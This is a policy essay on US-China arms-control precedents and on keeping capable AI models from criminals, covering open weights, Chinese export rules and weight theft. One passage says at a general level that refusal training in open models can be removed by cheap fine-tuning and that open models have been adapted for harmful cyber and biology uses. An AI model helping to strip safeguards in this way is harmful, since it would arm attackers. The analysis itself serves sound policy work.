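Finke recommends a four-month notice period for withdrawing from an agreement between China and the NATO countries that would cap the computing power used in training. He imagines a state outside the agreement that has been far behind, acquires enough chips to match the leading countries, and starts building a data centre. The members need to be able to leave in time to stay ahead of it. The fastest construction of a frontier data centre so far took about four months, while the quickest plan for a gigawatt-scale centre allows 12 months. Four months is fairly short by historical standards, at the 28th percentile of notice periods in a collection of 86 international agreements. Finke would omit the withdrawal clause if no outside state had a realistic chance of building frontier AI.

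Finke's reasoning limits how much notice a state would accept if it needed to get out quickly. A state that fears being left behind would instead want enough warning to respond before the other side gains an advantage. In a protocol on nonstate actors, the warning would have another use. If China gave four months' notice that it would allow its companies to publish a restricted kind of model, banks and hospitals everywhere would have four months to repair their software. Finke based his figure on construction times, but a protocol on releases would do better to use repair times.

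A notice period helps only if a government leaves the agreement openly. A government that intends to cheat can stay in and say nothing, so a notice period cannot replace monitoring. It also cannot undo what has already happened under the agreement. The follower would keep any chips the leader had supplied in exchange for its cooperation.

Finke also proposes a five-year term, with a possible two-year extension, during which a new organisation would work out when the members could safely relax the limits. Five years is much longer than the present lead, and neither government could know at the start which would be ahead at the end. More frequent reviews would let them adjust payments and inspections as the gap changed, but each review would also give whichever side had improved its position a chance to ask for better terms.

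## What happened when unequal powers negotiated arms agreements

The United States has often negotiated over arms as the stronger party, with very different results. In 1946 it offered to give up its monopoly on the atomic bomb and got no agreement, while a treaty it drafted with the Soviet Union in the 1960s is still in force. The outcome seems to have depended at least as much on what the weaker side expected to happen without a deal as on the size of the American lead.

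### The Baruch Plan

In mid-1946 the United States had about nine atomic bombs and no other country had any. On 14 June Bernard Baruch, a financier appointed by President Truman as the US delegate, presented a plan to the new United Nations Atomic Energy Commission. Under the plan, an international authority would own or manage all atomic activities that could lead to a bomb, and would license and inspect the rest. No member of the Security Council could veto the punishment of a country that broke the rules. Once this system was working, the United States would stop making bombs and dispose of the ones it had.

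The Soviet delegate, Andrei Gromyko, replied five days later with a plan that reversed the order. States would first ban the bomb and destroy their stocks within three months, then work out the controls.

Under Baruch's plan, the Soviet Union would have had to open its territory and hand over its own atomic programme while the United States still had bombs. Even after destroying them, the Americans would have known how to build more. Under Gromyko's plan, the United States would have destroyed its bombs without a way to check whether the Soviet Union was building some. The Soviet Union also disliked losing its veto in an organisation where the United States could usually count on a majority. The commission approved the American plan at the end of December by ten votes to none, with the Soviet Union and Poland abstaining. Without Soviet consent, the plan was never carried out. The Soviet Union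 tested its first bomb in August 1949, four years after the first American test.

The American lead gave Washington a reason to keep its bombs until inspection worked, and Moscow a reason to refuse inspection until the bombs were gone. A more generous offer might have failed too, because Stalin had good reason to expect the American monopoly to be short. He had ordered a crash programme in August 1945, and his spies had obtained much of the bomb's design. A protocol on AI models could lead to the same dispute over who acts first if Chinese companies had to stop publishing weights before American companies accepted any checks on their own conduct.

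### The Washington Naval Treaty

A country can also lead in its capacity to build. When the naval powers met in Washington in November 1921, Britain had the largest fleet. The Japanese delegation put the existing strengths of Britain, the United States and Japan at 147:100:70.5, as Tadashi Nakatani writes in the encyclopedia 1914-1918-online. But the United States and Japan were building on a large scale, and Britain could have dropped to third place if the race had continued.

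Charles Evans Hughes, the American Secretary of State, proposed that the United States, Britain and Japan build no capital ships (the largest warships) for ten years, scrap those under construction and fix their total tonnage at a ratio of 5:5:3. Britain's fleet was nearly 50% larger than the American one, and it gave up that lead in return for guaranteed equality. The United States gave up ships it was already building and could probably have afforded to finish.

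Japan had wanted 70 per cent of the American tonnage instead of 60. Naval planners commonly assumed that a fleet attacking across an ocean needed about 1.5 times the defender's strength. At 70 per cent, the American fleet would have been 1.43 times the size of Japan's, just short of that margin. At 60 per cent, it was 1.67 times the size. Both navies thought a Japanese fleet of 70 per cent could win in the western Pacific, so the ten-point difference mattered greatly to both.

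The chief Japanese delegate, Admiral Katō Tomosaburō, overruled his own officers and accepted the lower figure. He wanted good relations with the United States and knew his country could hardly afford the race. Katō also saw that the limits would shrink the American fleet, according to the National WWII Museum's *The Washington Naval Conference of 1921-22*. In return for accepting the ratio, he obtained a ban on new fortifications on many of the Pacific islands the three countries held, which would make it harder for an American fleet to fight near Japan.

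According to the NSA, the US signals intelligence agency, American codebreakers in Herbert Yardley's Cipher Bureau read the Japanese delegation's messages during the conference, which also helped the American negotiators hold Japan to its minimum position. Yardley published the story in 1931, causing an outcry in Japan.

The treaty did not provide for inspections. Coe and Vaynman (2019), in *Why Arms Control Is So Rare*, explain that spies and newspapers were enough to monitor compliance, because battleships were enormous, took years to build and stood in open shipyards. The British Admiralty admitted that small excesses in tonnage might escape notice but expected to detect large ones. Talks on armies and air forces failed in the same period. Factories that made civilian aircraft could switch to bombers, and conscription let an army expand quickly, so governments could not verify limits without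 inspectors. Britain refused to admit inspectors, partly because they would have seen how low its stocks of war material had fallen. Restricting access to AI models is more like restricting aircraft than battleships, since the same model can repair a company's software or help someone break into it.

Competition soon moved to cruisers, which the treaty had left unlimited in number. A second treaty, signed in London in 1930, allowed Japan close to 70 per cent of the American tonnage in smaller warships overall, but hardliners in the Japanese navy attacked it too. On 29 December 1934 Japan gave notice that it would leave the Washington treaty. The Japanese ambassador, Saito, explained that his government wanted to end the ratio system altogether (*The Japanese Ambassador (Saito) to the Secretary of State*). The American Secretary of State, Cordell Hull, expressed regret but accepted that any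 nation had the right not to renew a treaty (*Statement of the Secretary of State, Mr. Cordell Hull*, 1934). The limits lapsed at the end of 1936.

According to the Press Association's *Naval Treaty Denounced*, Saito said that Japan would discard half its navy if all three countries accepted a "common maximum limit". The treaty ratio of capital ships was 10 for the United States to 6 for Japan, so a common limit of 3 would have required the United States to scrap 70 per cent of its capital ships and Japan half. Japan would also have gained the equality it had lacked since 1922.

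A fixed ratio suited Japan while it expected to fall further behind without one, but a more nationalist government came to resent the ratio, thinking Japan could do better. An agreement that openly wrote the American lead in AI into its terms, for instance by allowing American companies to train larger models than Chinese companies could, would probably meet the same objection much sooner, because the lead is a matter of months.

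### The agreements of 1972

In 1964 the United States proposed that both superpowers freeze their numbers of long-range missiles and bombers. The United States had several times as many of these missiles as the Soviet Union, which rejected the proposal. Over the next eight years the Soviet Union built land-based missiles faster than the United States and overtook it in number. In May 1972 President Nixon and the Soviet leader, Leonid Brezhnev, signed two agreements from the Strategic Arms Limitation Talks (SALT I).

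The Interim Agreement of 1972 froze missile launchers for five years. It allowed the United States 1,054 launchers on land and up to 710 on submarines, and the Soviet Union about 1,618 on land and up to 950 on submarines. The United States could accept lower limits because the agreement did not cover bombers, of which it had more, or limit the number of warheads on each missile. The United States also had about twice as many strategic warheads as the Soviet Union. Parity was therefore a rough balance between different advantages. Many US senators still disliked the arrangement, and Senator Henry Jackson persuaded Congress to ask that no future treaty leave the United States with lower limits than the Soviet Union.

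The other agreement, the Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty, limited each side to two missile defence sites, and later to one, so neither country could hope to strike first and block the retaliation. *The Purposes of Arms Control* (2018) argues that the treaty succeeded because its American supporters variously wanted disarmament, stability and advantage over the Soviet Union, and it served all three aims at once. Bessent's protocol could likewise attract both Americans who fear criminals and Americans who want to hold China back, although China would be less likely to join if it thought the second group was setting the terms.

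Under SALT I, the United States and the Soviet Union used satellites to check on each other and promised not to interfere with each other's satellites. Coe and Vaynman argue that better satellites explain why SALT I succeeded where the freeze proposed in 1964 had failed. But a freeze in 1964 would also have locked the Soviet Union into a large disadvantage, while the one in 1972 did not. Parity and good surveillance arrived in the same years, so comparing the two negotiations can't show which made the agreement possible.

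The Interim Agreement expired in 1977, though both governments said they would continue to respect its limits. The Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty lasted until 2002, when the United States left it. The Soviet Union no longer existed, and President George W. Bush said the treaty hindered defences against terrorists and "rogue-state" missiles, as Finke recounts. Threats from third parties gave the stronger side a reason to leave an agreement with its old rival, though such threats are supposed to bring the United States and China together on AI.

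### The Non-Proliferation Treaty

In 1968, four years before SALT I, the superpowers agreed to keep nuclear weapons away from other countries. Under the Non-Proliferation Treaty, states without nuclear weapons promised not to acquire them in return for access to civilian nuclear technology and a promise that the nuclear powers would negotiate about disarmament. The Carnegie Endowment (2010) points out that nobody could have forced so many countries to give up the right to build a bomb. Many of them could do without one because they trusted their superpower ally to protect them.

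Political scientists used to explain the Nuclear Nonproliferation Treaty either as a cartel, in which the superpowers imposed the rules on everybody else, or as a grand bargain, which most countries joined because they benefited. Coe and Vaynman (2015) combine the two explanations in *Collusion and the Nuclear Nonproliferation Regime*. In their account, most states would rather live without nuclear weapons if their neighbours do the same, so they comply voluntarily. A few want the bomb anyway, and the superpowers have to coerce them, which is feasible only if there are few such states. Both superpowers have to take part, because otherwise a state under pressure from one could turn to the other for help, and the enforcing superpower would lose influence to its rival.

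Coe and Vaynman call this collusion because the two governments reached their understanding in private, sometimes disguised it, and acted at the expense of other states. Elisabeth Roehrlich summarizes their reasoning in *Article Review Forum 68*, a collection of reviews introduced by Maddux (2017). The superpowers could have pushed for a treaty in the 1950s, but each then saw advantages in letting certain allies have nuclear weapons. Coe and Vaynman argue that the superpowers changed their minds after France and China had acquired the bomb and become troublesome allies. Each then gave up the option of giving its allies nuclear weapons. This was a real concession for the United States, which had been discussing a shared nuclear force with West Germany and other NATO members.

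Leopoldo Nuti, another of the reviewers in Maddux, doubts that France and China were the main reason the superpowers came to terms. He thinks they did so because the Soviet Union was approaching parity and each could now destroy the other. Moscow wanted the treaty chiefly to keep nuclear weapons from West Germany. Nuti supports this with a Soviet diplomat's remark that a nuclear India or Pakistan would cause no serious international tension, whereas West German weapons would raise the danger of a third world war. When India tested a nuclear device in 1974, the Soviet Union did not criticise it. West Germany had signed the treaty by then, and a nuclear India could help to balance China. The United States was similarly flexible about Pakistan. Harold Brown, President Carter's defence secretary, said that Washington still objected to the Pakistani programme but would set the matter aside "for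 the time being".

Nuti's evidence does not refute the idea of collusion, but it shows that each superpower helped to stop the spread of weapons where this served its other aims and ignored the spread where it did not. Cooperation against criminals who use AI models could become just as selective. A government might act against a gang that robs banks in both countries but ignore one that attacks only the other country, especially if that gang is a proxy (a nominally private group that the government tolerates or directs).

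Under the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty, international inspectors check the nuclear material of states without nuclear weapons. The treaty did not oblige either superpower to open its weapons sites to the other, which made it much easier for them to agree on than a limit on their own arsenals. It remains in force, although North Korea announced its withdrawal in 2003, and India, Pakistan and Israel never joined. More than 30 states have explored nuclear weapons at some point, and nine now have them. Coe and Vaynman's 2015 paper concludes that the treaty and its enforcement substantially reduced the spread of nuclear weapons, whereas earlier studies had found little effect.

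The treaty is a weaker precedent for AI than it appears. Its members were states, which had territory to inspect and an interest in reactors and protection. Criminal gangs cannot sign a treaty and have little use for reactors or protection, so the United States and China would have to keep models from them by controlling their own companies. Rivalry may also weaken this kind of cooperation. The Quincy Institute's *Prospects and Problems for Reinvigorating Superpower Nuclear Cooperation* argues that great-power competition is already eroding the nuclear arrangements. Julia Macdonald, also writing in Maddux's collection, asks whether a rising China would want to collude with the United States as the Soviet Union did, and leaves the question open.

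### Cooperative Threat Reduction

The Soviet Union broke up in December 1991, leaving about 30,000 nuclear weapons and successor governments that could barely pay the people guarding them. Russia inherited more warheads than the United States had, but the United States had more money and was better able to keep order. In late November, Congress had passed a law sponsored by Senators Sam Nunn and Richard Lugar that let the government spend up to $400 million of the defence budget on securing and dismantling Soviet weapons. This grew into the Cooperative Threat Reduction programme, which cost several billion dollars over the next two decades.

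The United States paid for strong containers, safer railway wagons and storage buildings, and for cutting up missiles and submarines. In 1994 it flew about 600 kilograms of highly enriched uranium out of a poorly guarded plant in Kazakhstan. Ukraine, Belarus and Kazakhstan had sent all their warheads to Russia by the end of 1996, after receiving help, compensation and political assurances from abroad. Russia gave up mostly weapons it would have had to retire anyway, and it let Americans into places that had been secret a few years before.

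American officials had the right to check how Russia used the money and equipment, a much narrower right than one to verify what was in the Russian arsenal. Russia kept them out of some of its most sensitive sites. Critics in Congress complained that the aid freed Russian money for new weapons, which it may have done to some extent. But a fence around a uranium store does little to help a country fight a war, so the United States could pay for one without giving up much of its advantage.

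The main agreement with Russia expired in 2013, and the two countries replaced it with a narrower one. At the end of 2014 Russia told the United States that it would stop most of the remaining joint work on nuclear security. Relations had broken down over Ukraine, and Russia, whose weakness had been the basis for the cooperation, had recovered enough to afford its own guards.

This case had the aim closest to Bessent's of the five, since both governments feared that thieves or terrorists would get hold of something dangerous. But most Chinese developers publish their models' weights, so paying for better security would not keep the models from anyone. The United States would have to compensate Chinese companies for the users and income they would lose by not publishing, and China in 2026 needs American money far less than Russia did in 1991.

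### Comparing the cases

| Case | Who was ahead | What the stronger side gave | How long it lasted |
|---|---|---|---|
| Baruch Plan | The United States, with a monopoly | A promise to disarm later | No agreement |
| Washington Naval Treaty | Britain in ships, the United States in building capacity | Unfinished ships and new Pacific bases | Until 1936 |
| Agreements of 1972 | Neither by much | Higher Soviet limits on launchers | 5 years for launchers, 30 for missile defences |
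| Non-Proliferation Treaty | The two superpowers, over everyone else | Civilian technology and the option of arming allies | Still in force |
| Cooperative Threat Reduction | The United States in money, Russia in warheads | Money and equipment | In Russia, a little over 20 years |

Five well-known cases can show what is possible, but they are weaker evidence of what is likely, and they cannot establish what makes an agreement succeed. Coe and Vaynman set out to explain why most arms races produce no agreement, and picking famous negotiations leaves out nearly all of those failures. The cases also differ in so many ways that a reader could credit the outcome to technology, money or the personalities involved.

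With that caution, a lead seems to have made agreement easier when the weaker side expected to fall further behind and harder when it expected to catch up. Britain and Japan accepted American terms in 1922 because they feared losing a building race. The Soviet Union refused American terms in 1946 and 1964, when it could hope to close the gap by itself, and both times it succeeded. This fits McGuire's view that China will not accept limits while it believes it can catch up. It gives less support to his hope that China would keep its word after accepting them, since Japan left the naval treaty when it no longer accepted being weaker.

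The Partial Test Ban Treaty of 1963 is an exception to the pattern. The United States was well ahead and the Soviet Union was working hard to catch up, yet they agreed to stop testing nuclear weapons in the air, in space and under water. Each could detect most such tests from outside the other's territory, and both could keep testing underground. Easy verification and limited concessions may therefore make up for a large gap in capability. A War on the Rocks analysis of past agreements also questions the common assumption that arms control must preserve parity and symmetry.

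The United States and the Soviet Union found it easier to deny weapons to third parties than to limit each other, judging by the Non-Proliferation Treaty and the Strategic Arms Limitation Talks. The treaty came first, has lasted longer and required neither superpower to reduce its arsenal. But in the test ban negotiations in Moscow in July 1963, the two governments agreed to limit their own testing and could not agree to stop a third country from getting the bomb. President Kennedy had told his envoy, Averell Harriman, to find out whether Nikita Khrushchev would help prevent China from building one. Khrushchev showed no interest because he did not want to be seen siding with Washington against another communist state. China tested a bomb in October 1964.

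The stronger side gave up something of value in every case that ended in an agreement, though only Cooperative Threat Reduction involved large cash payments. When the stronger side only promised to give something later, as in 1946, the other side refused. The concessions that worked best, such as civilian reactors and secure containers, did little to reduce the stronger side's military advantage. The ban on Pacific fortifications was a bigger sacrifice, because it weakened the American position in the region where a war was most likely.

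Germany after the First World War is an exception, because the victors imposed arms limits without compensating it. The Treaty of Versailles limited its army, banned its air force, and gave Allied inspectors wide powers. According to Coe and Vaynman, even the French, who distrusted Germany most, admitted that this supervision had worked. It worked because Germany had lost a war and Allied troops occupied part of its territory. When the Allies withdrew their inspectors in the 1920s, the British worried that they would no longer know whether Germany was complying, and in the 1930s Germany rearmed. The United States has no comparable hold over China, so it will probably have to offer something in return for any restrictions that China would not adopt for its own reasons.

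## What keeping capable models from nonstate actors requires

A criminal gang or terrorist group can download a model whose developer has published the weights, steal the weights of a private model, or open an account with a company that hosts one. It can also use a cheaper copy that someone else has made by distillation, or be given a model by an employee or a friendly government. A group that finds one of these routes closed will try another, so a protocol between the United States and China would have to address all of them to some degree.

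| Route | Who can close it | What one state can do alone |
|---|---|---|
| Open release | The developer or its government, before publication | Stop its own companies, but not foreign ones |
| Theft of weights | Every organisation that holds a copy | Protect the copies within its reach |
| Use of a hosted model | The provider | Make its own providers screen users, who may then go abroad |
| Distillation | The provider of the copied model, in part | Slow the copying and punish companies it can reach |
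| Supply by an insider | The insider's employer | Enforce good security at home |
| Supply by a state | That state | Refrain itself, and try to deter others |

Neither government can close any of these routes worldwide on its own. Open release currently matters most, because a gang has little reason to steal a model when it can download one nearly as good.

### The open models now available

The strongest open-weight models are mostly Chinese. Artificial Analysis (2026), which compares models, launched a new version of its index on 27 October. Kimi K3.1 Pro, from the Chinese company Moonshot, scored 46, and the best hosted model, Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5, scored 58. Moonshot published Kimi's weights soon after the launch, according to PYMNTS's *Open Models Crowd the Top as Kimi and Mistral Match the Frontier*. The leading models whose weights were already public included DeepSeek V4.1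 Flash and Z.ai's GLM-5.3, both Chinese. Some American companies also publish weights, including Meta for Muse Glimmer and Nvidia for Nemotron, as does Mistral in France.

Artificial Analysis put the gap between open and hosted models at 12 points, up from 3. Some of the increase probably comes from the new tests, since 60% of the index is now based on private questions or withheld answers, which developers can't train on. At about the same time, PYMNTS reported that the gap had narrowed, citing a financial research test on which Kimi K3.1 Pro beat OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra. Neither measure shows how useful the models would be to someone attacking a bank's network.

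Guardrails do little to make an open model safe. Late in training, developers usually teach a model to refuse dangerous requests, but anyone with the weights can undo this with further training that uses a tiny fraction of the original computing power. Kristy Loke and Stephen Casper, writing in The Wire China, report that researchers with small computing budgets and varying expertise have adapted open models for harmful uses in biology and cyber operations, in much less time than building such a model would take. A promise to publish only models with good guardrails would therefore add little protection.

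Leaving dangerous skills out of a model should last longer than training it to refuse. Tencent reduced the cyber functions of its Hy4 model before releasing it in November, and Moonshot did something similar with Kimi K3.1 Pro, according to Ding and Anderson in *Chinese AI firms scale back cyber capabilities amid proposed export ban*. Xiaojian Li, who founded the Chinese safety company Fangcun AI, told them that removing material on cyber attacks from the training data makes misuse harder but does not eliminate it. Someone with the weights can still teach the model the missing skills, though that takes more data and skill than removing its refusals.

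Criminals already use open models. In October the security company CrowdStrike said that hackers had used DeepSeek's model in attacks on organisations in 14 countries. This is good evidence that open models appeal to attackers, but it doesn't show whether the hackers could have carried out the attacks without one.

### Whether China requires its best models to stay closed

*How the US and China Can Step Back from the Battle* (MacCarthy, July 2026) said that China was moving towards requiring its most capable models to be closed and available only to approved users. Reuters had reported that month that China's Ministry of Commerce was discussing limits on foreign access with Alibaba, ByteDance and Z.ai. But Transpacifica's *Is China about to constrain open AI models?* pointed out that officials had not decided what the limits would cover or whether to impose them.

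China's commerce ministry published a draft on 16 October that would add 23 AI technologies to China's list of technologies whose export is banned or requires a licence. Companies would need a licence to export a model's weights if the model used at least 10^26 calculations in training, has at least 2 trillion parameters (the numbers that make up the weights), or ranks in the world's top ten on one of several measures. ChinaTalk's *MOFCOM's New Rules and the Future of Chinese AI* (2026) found that the largest Chinese models had used about a fifth of the 10^26 calculations and that only four had passed the parameter limit. The top-ten test could cover many more, because the ministry did not say whose rankings would count.

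The exemptions make these rules less strict than they look. A company that publishes its weights could get its licence automatically, and the controls would not apply to technology already in the public domain. Foreign customers could keep using a restricted model over a network, although installing it on servers abroad would count as an export, according to Akin's *New Chinese Export Control Measures Tighten Restrictions* (2026). On 3 December, Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer's *China Proposes Expanded Export Controls On AI, Biomedicine And Solar PV Technologies* (2026) still described the changes as proposals.

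One requirement, that companies register with the ministry before exporting the listed technologies, took effect immediately. Within a week, state media said that DeepSeek and MiniMax had registered and completed open releases, as relayed in IT之家's *DeepSeek、MiniMax 已顺利履行登记手续，完成开源和海外授权使用*.

China therefore does not yet require its most capable models to stay closed. Alibaba withheld the weights of its latest flagship model, but this seems to have been a business decision, since it had also kept its best model private in the spring while its competitors continued to publish. Thorbecke argues in *No, China isn’t killing its open AI (yet)* that Beijing is making clear it could stop the flow of open models. Registration makes releases easier to stop because officials learn in advance what companies plan to release.

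The part of the draft closest to Bessent's aim is an outright ban on exporting AI technology that generates malicious code and could attack critical infrastructure. The ministry said that such technology could threaten "the shared security of humanity" if nonstate actors acquired it, according to Global Times' *China's proposed AI tech export controls aim to ensure safety*. China proposed this ban without any announced American concession, which is encouraging for those who favour parallel action. But it is unclear whether the ban would cover general models that write malicious code well or only tools built for that purpose. An export ban also would not keep the technology from gangs inside China.

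The ministry probably has other motives too. ChinaTalk interprets several of the controls as protection for Chinese intellectual property, and Charles Li of the security company TeamT5 told Ding and Anderson that Beijing increasingly sees cyber capabilities as strategic assets. A government might write much the same rule to keep a model from American companies as to keep it from criminals, but if it cared only about the companies, it would not bother to enforce the rule against a gang that attacks Americans.

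The timing fits a pattern that Singer and Sheehan (2025) traced back to 2017 in *China's AI Policy at the Crossroads*. China has favoured growth when it felt technologically weak and control when it felt strong. If the pattern holds, China would become more likely to limit open release as the American lead shrinks, contrary to Bessent's view that the lead makes China cooperative. Another explanation is that Chinese models have become more dangerous, which would also happen as the lead shrinks.

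### American policy on open models

The United States does not restrict the publication of weights, and it lets private companies use Chinese models. In October the government ordered federal civilian agencies to remove DeepSeek products from their systems (Global Times, *What does the Wuzhen summit reveal about China-US AI cooperation*, 2026). Officials have also discussed making companies such as Airbnb disclose their use of Chinese models (Hindustan Times, *Trump administration weighs forcing US firms to disclose Chinese AI use*). In July Bessent threatened sanctions against Chinese companies that distil American models, but by mid-October the government had not added any to its main trade blacklist over distillation (CTB with Zhou Zhou, *Washington Is Not Banning Chinese Open-Weight Models*, 2026).

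These measures address American dependence on Chinese technology and the copying of American models, but they don't stop criminals from downloading open-weight models. A congressional report in November recommended that the United States build up its own open-weight industry. If American developers then published models closer to the frontier, nonstate actors could get capable models sooner.

MacCarthy's proposal is more relevant to keeping models from criminals. He wants independent auditors to test models for cyber, biological and loss-of-control risks before release, and would require cloud companies and download sites to refuse foreign open models that fail. This would make casual downloading harder. But Loke and Casper note that people also share weights through channels that no one monitors. The tests would therefore have to happen before a model is first published, and a Chinese model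 would have to be tested in China.

### Why a ban would cost the follower more

Companies with the best models can charge for access and lose nothing by keeping the weights private. A company that is several months behind needs another way to attract users. According to ChinaTalk, Chinese companies won trust and users around the world by releasing their models openly, though they gave up some revenue. Open release also lets developers elsewhere improve the models on chips that Chinese companies can't easily buy, as Yoon argued in March 2025 in *Why China is suddenly flooding the market with powerful AI models*.

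The strategy has worked well in the United States. In August, 60% of American traffic on OpenRouter, a service that passes customers' requests to different models, went to open-weight models, most of them Chinese, according to *China Is Winning The Open-Weight AI War* (Uren, 2026). American models can cost up to 30 times as much for the same amount of text. OpenRouter's figures would overstate the Chinese share of the wider market if its customers are unusually willing to switch models, but they also leave out companies that run open models on their own machines.

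Open Chinese models appeal to companies for more than their price. Airbnb told Reuters that it uses a few Chinese models, all open, and only through approved American providers, so that its data stays separate. It could not do this if Alibaba offered the models only from its own servers in China. Alibaba could license the weights privately to an American cloud company, but the draft might require an export licence for that. Anthropic and OpenAI never published the weights of their best models, so they would lose no such customers under a ban on publishing.

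China would lose less from a narrow ban than from a broad one. A customer-service agent does not need to write malicious code, and a rule that kept only dangerous abilities out of published models would leave most of the business intact. In the payoff example given earlier, the follower would join without payment if it lost less than 5 by restricting its models, instead of the 6 assumed there, and a narrow rule might achieve that. But skill in writing software overlaps with skill in attacking it. The maker of the coding tool Cursor built its own model on a version of Moonshot's Kimi, and such customers would notice if Moonshot removed too much.

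A rule on open release would also be unusually easy to check. Loke and Casper point out that researchers anywhere can inspect a published model without trusting its developer or visiting its data centre, and they recommend open models as a starting point for cooperation for this reason. Inspectors should test what a model can do after further training, since criminals won't use it as released. They would also need a way to handle cases where weights appear online anonymously and the developer says a thief published them.

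### What guarding closed models achieves

If open models trail the best hosted ones by 4 to 7 months, as in the earlier Mythos dates, even perfect guarding of closed models would delay a gang's access by only about that long. The delay would be somewhat longer if the gang struggled to rent enough chips to run a large model, or if the open developer had removed the relevant ability from its model.

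No one guards weights perfectly. Suppose that ten organisations hold copies of a model's weights, perhaps the developer, some cloud companies and a few government agencies, and that each has a 5% chance of losing a copy in a given year. If the risks are independent, the chance that nobody loses one is 0.95^10, or about 60%, after one year and 0.95^20, or about 36%, after two. These numbers are invented to illustrate how quickly small risks add up when one loss is enough.

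Over 4 to 7 months, the chance that all ten copies stay safe is between 84% and 74%, so theft is the smaller worry while open models follow so closely behind. If both governments held back open models of that level for two years, there would be a 64% chance that at least one copy would be stolen, and theft would become a serious threat to the arrangement. Security standards for weights and limits on open release are therefore each worth more when the other is in place.

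Reducing the number of holders from ten to five would raise the two-year chance of no loss from 36% to about 60%. Halving the risk at each of the ten would do about as much. Careless holders have a disproportionate effect: if nine organisations each have a 1% annual risk and the tenth has a 20% risk, the chance of no loss in a year is 73%. Perfect security at the nine careful organisations would raise that chance only to 80%, while cutting the tenth's risk to 1% would raise it to 90%.

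In reality the risks are correlated, since many organisations use the same software and one flaw could expose several at once. Not every theft would give criminals a model, because an intelligence service that stole one would probably want to keep it to itself.

### Hosted models and copies of them

Hosted access is the easiest route to close again after a mistake, because a provider can refuse a customer or cut one off. But each government can impose screening only on providers within its reach. American AI companies officially bar users in China, yet MacCarthy reports that their models are popular with Chinese researchers, who use them through intermediaries abroad. A gang could do the same, or choose a provider in a country with weaker rules. The Chinese draft would not prevent this, because it leaves the use of hosted models from abroad uncontrolled.

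Distillation is a less direct route. Few gangs have the skill and computing power to copy a frontier model, but a company can do so and then publish the result. Distillation therefore matters to a protocol on nonstate actors mainly because it may shorten the delay before an open model catches up. Anthropic introduced new safeguards in October, including one that stops users from altering the record of a conversation to extract the model's reasoning. Such safeguards can slow copying but hardly prevent it. The government of the country where the copying company is based could stop it more directly if it were willing to act.

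### Insiders, states and proxies

An employee who can copy a model's weights can get past defences built to keep out outsiders. The employer can reduce this danger by giving fewer people access to the weights and requiring two of them to approve any copying, and its government can insist on such precautions. It is harder to prevent a foreign government from supplying a model to nonstate actors, because no other government can stop it.

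A government can usually help a criminal group without openly handing over a model. It can give the model to a proxy, or just leave the group alone while it attacks foreigners. To show that the government had broken a promise, the victim state would need evidence that the group used a particular model and got it from that government. If the model is open, the second point is almost impossible to prove because anyone could have downloaded it. Open release therefore also makes it easier for governments to deny supporting criminals. A hosted model's provider might have records that settle the matter, but they may be held in the suspected country.

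Russia's treatment of ransomware gangs, which lock up victims' computers and demand payment, shows how much cooperation over proxies depends on politics. In January 2022, Russia's security service arrested members of the REvil gang and said it had acted on information from the United States. Russia invaded Ukraine the next month, and the cooperation soon ended.

Under a protocol, each government could agree to cut off the accounts and computing power of a group on its territory within a fixed time after the other government provides evidence about the group. The accusing government could then watch whether the attacks stopped, without having to prove who supplied the model. But it would have to share evidence that might reveal how it gathers intelligence, and enforcement could still be as selective as it was under the Non-Proliferation Treaty.

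### Third countries and Resolution 1540

Even if the United States and China both kept their promises, other countries could supply models. Mistral, a French company, published the weights of its Large 4 model in November, and an agreement between Washington and Beijing would not bind it. Some countries may also matter because they host data centres, or because their police are too weak to pursue a gang. China's commerce ministry has promised to make AI exports easier within the World AI Cooperation Organization, a body launched in Shanghai. If those exports include weights, there will be more holders who might lose a copy.

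The United Nations Security Council faced a similar problem with nuclear, chemical and biological weapons. In April 2004, after the exposure of a Pakistani-led network that sold nuclear technology, it unanimously adopted Resolution 1540. The resolution forbids states to support nonstate actors that try to acquire such weapons or the means to deliver them. States must also criminalize such attempts, account for and physically protect sensitive materials, and control their borders and exports. These obligations bind all UN members, whether or not they have joined the relevant treaties.

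Its definition of a nonstate actor, a person or entity "not acting under the lawful authority of any State", is useful when governments work through proxies. If a government disowns a gang, the gang falls under the definition and the rule bars the government from helping it. To avoid the rule, the government would have to acknowledge that the gang acts under its authority and answer for what the gang did.

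Resolution 1540 already applies to AI in a limited way, since a state that gave terrorists a model to help them make a biological weapon would be supporting an attempt the resolution forbids. The resolution's duty to control exports covers "related materials", which include technology on national control lists that could be used to make such weapons. A government could arguably bring some AI models within that duty by listing them. Cyber attacks, the main cause of alarm in the spring of 2026, fall outside the resolution.

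A Security Council resolution on AI modeled on Resolution 1540 would apply to third countries, unlike a bilateral protocol, but it would do less for verification. Under Resolution 1540, each state chooses its own "appropriate effective" measures and reports on them to a committee that has no inspectors and cannot impose penalties. Any of the Council's five permanent members could also veto a text that threatened its own companies or proxies.

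### The Brookings-Tsinghua exchange

The Brookings Institution's *AI risks from non-state actors* collects four essays written before the Beijing summit. In them, specialists from an unofficial dialogue between Brookings and Tsinghua University debate whether the United States and China could cooperate against nonstate actors.

Kyle Chan of Brookings proposes common safety guidelines for models, so that criminals can't turn to whichever country has the laxest ones. He also wants the two governments to share information about people who have tried to misuse AI, including examples of their prompts. A hotline would help if a group attacked one country and made it look like the other's doing. Chan's guidelines rely on limiting what models will produce, so they would work much better for hosted models than for open ones.

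Michael O'Hanlon supports Chan's proposals but doubts they are enough. Computers and biological laboratories lack the large, distinctive sites that make nuclear arms control feasible, and states have not agreed on how to verify compliance with the Biological Weapons Convention. He recommends screening the customers of companies that make DNA, but thinks such controls will succeed only if the major powers stop using advanced technology against each other. He even calls for a settlement between China and Taiwan. That condition is very demanding, given that the superpowers agreed on the Non-Proliferation Treaty while they were still rivals.

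Qi Haotian accepts most of Chan's analysis but thinks the danger comes from combinations, such as a biological design tool used in a badly supervised laboratory. He wants cooperation to start with narrow problems and small steps, such as parallel guardrails on how models answer chemical and biological questions. He also insists that cooperation must not hold back development, and he prefers stronger institutions and safeguards to broad limits on the spread of AI. A general ban on open release would therefore be unacceptable to him, but his emphasis on clearly defined, high-risk uses leaves room for a narrow ban.

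Zheng Lefeng asks whether two countries are enough. She attributes the success of nuclear non-proliferation to tight control of materials, duties on states to regulate their own companies and citizens, and a shared conviction that nuclear terrorism is unacceptable. AI has no scarce material to control, so Zheng proposes that the United States and China agree on "red lines" and then promote them through the United Nations. She also argues that cooperation should be easier here than in other areas because neither country would have to restrain its own AI development. That is true of hosted models, but a rule meant to restrict third parties would also restrict a Chinese company whose business depends on publishing weights.

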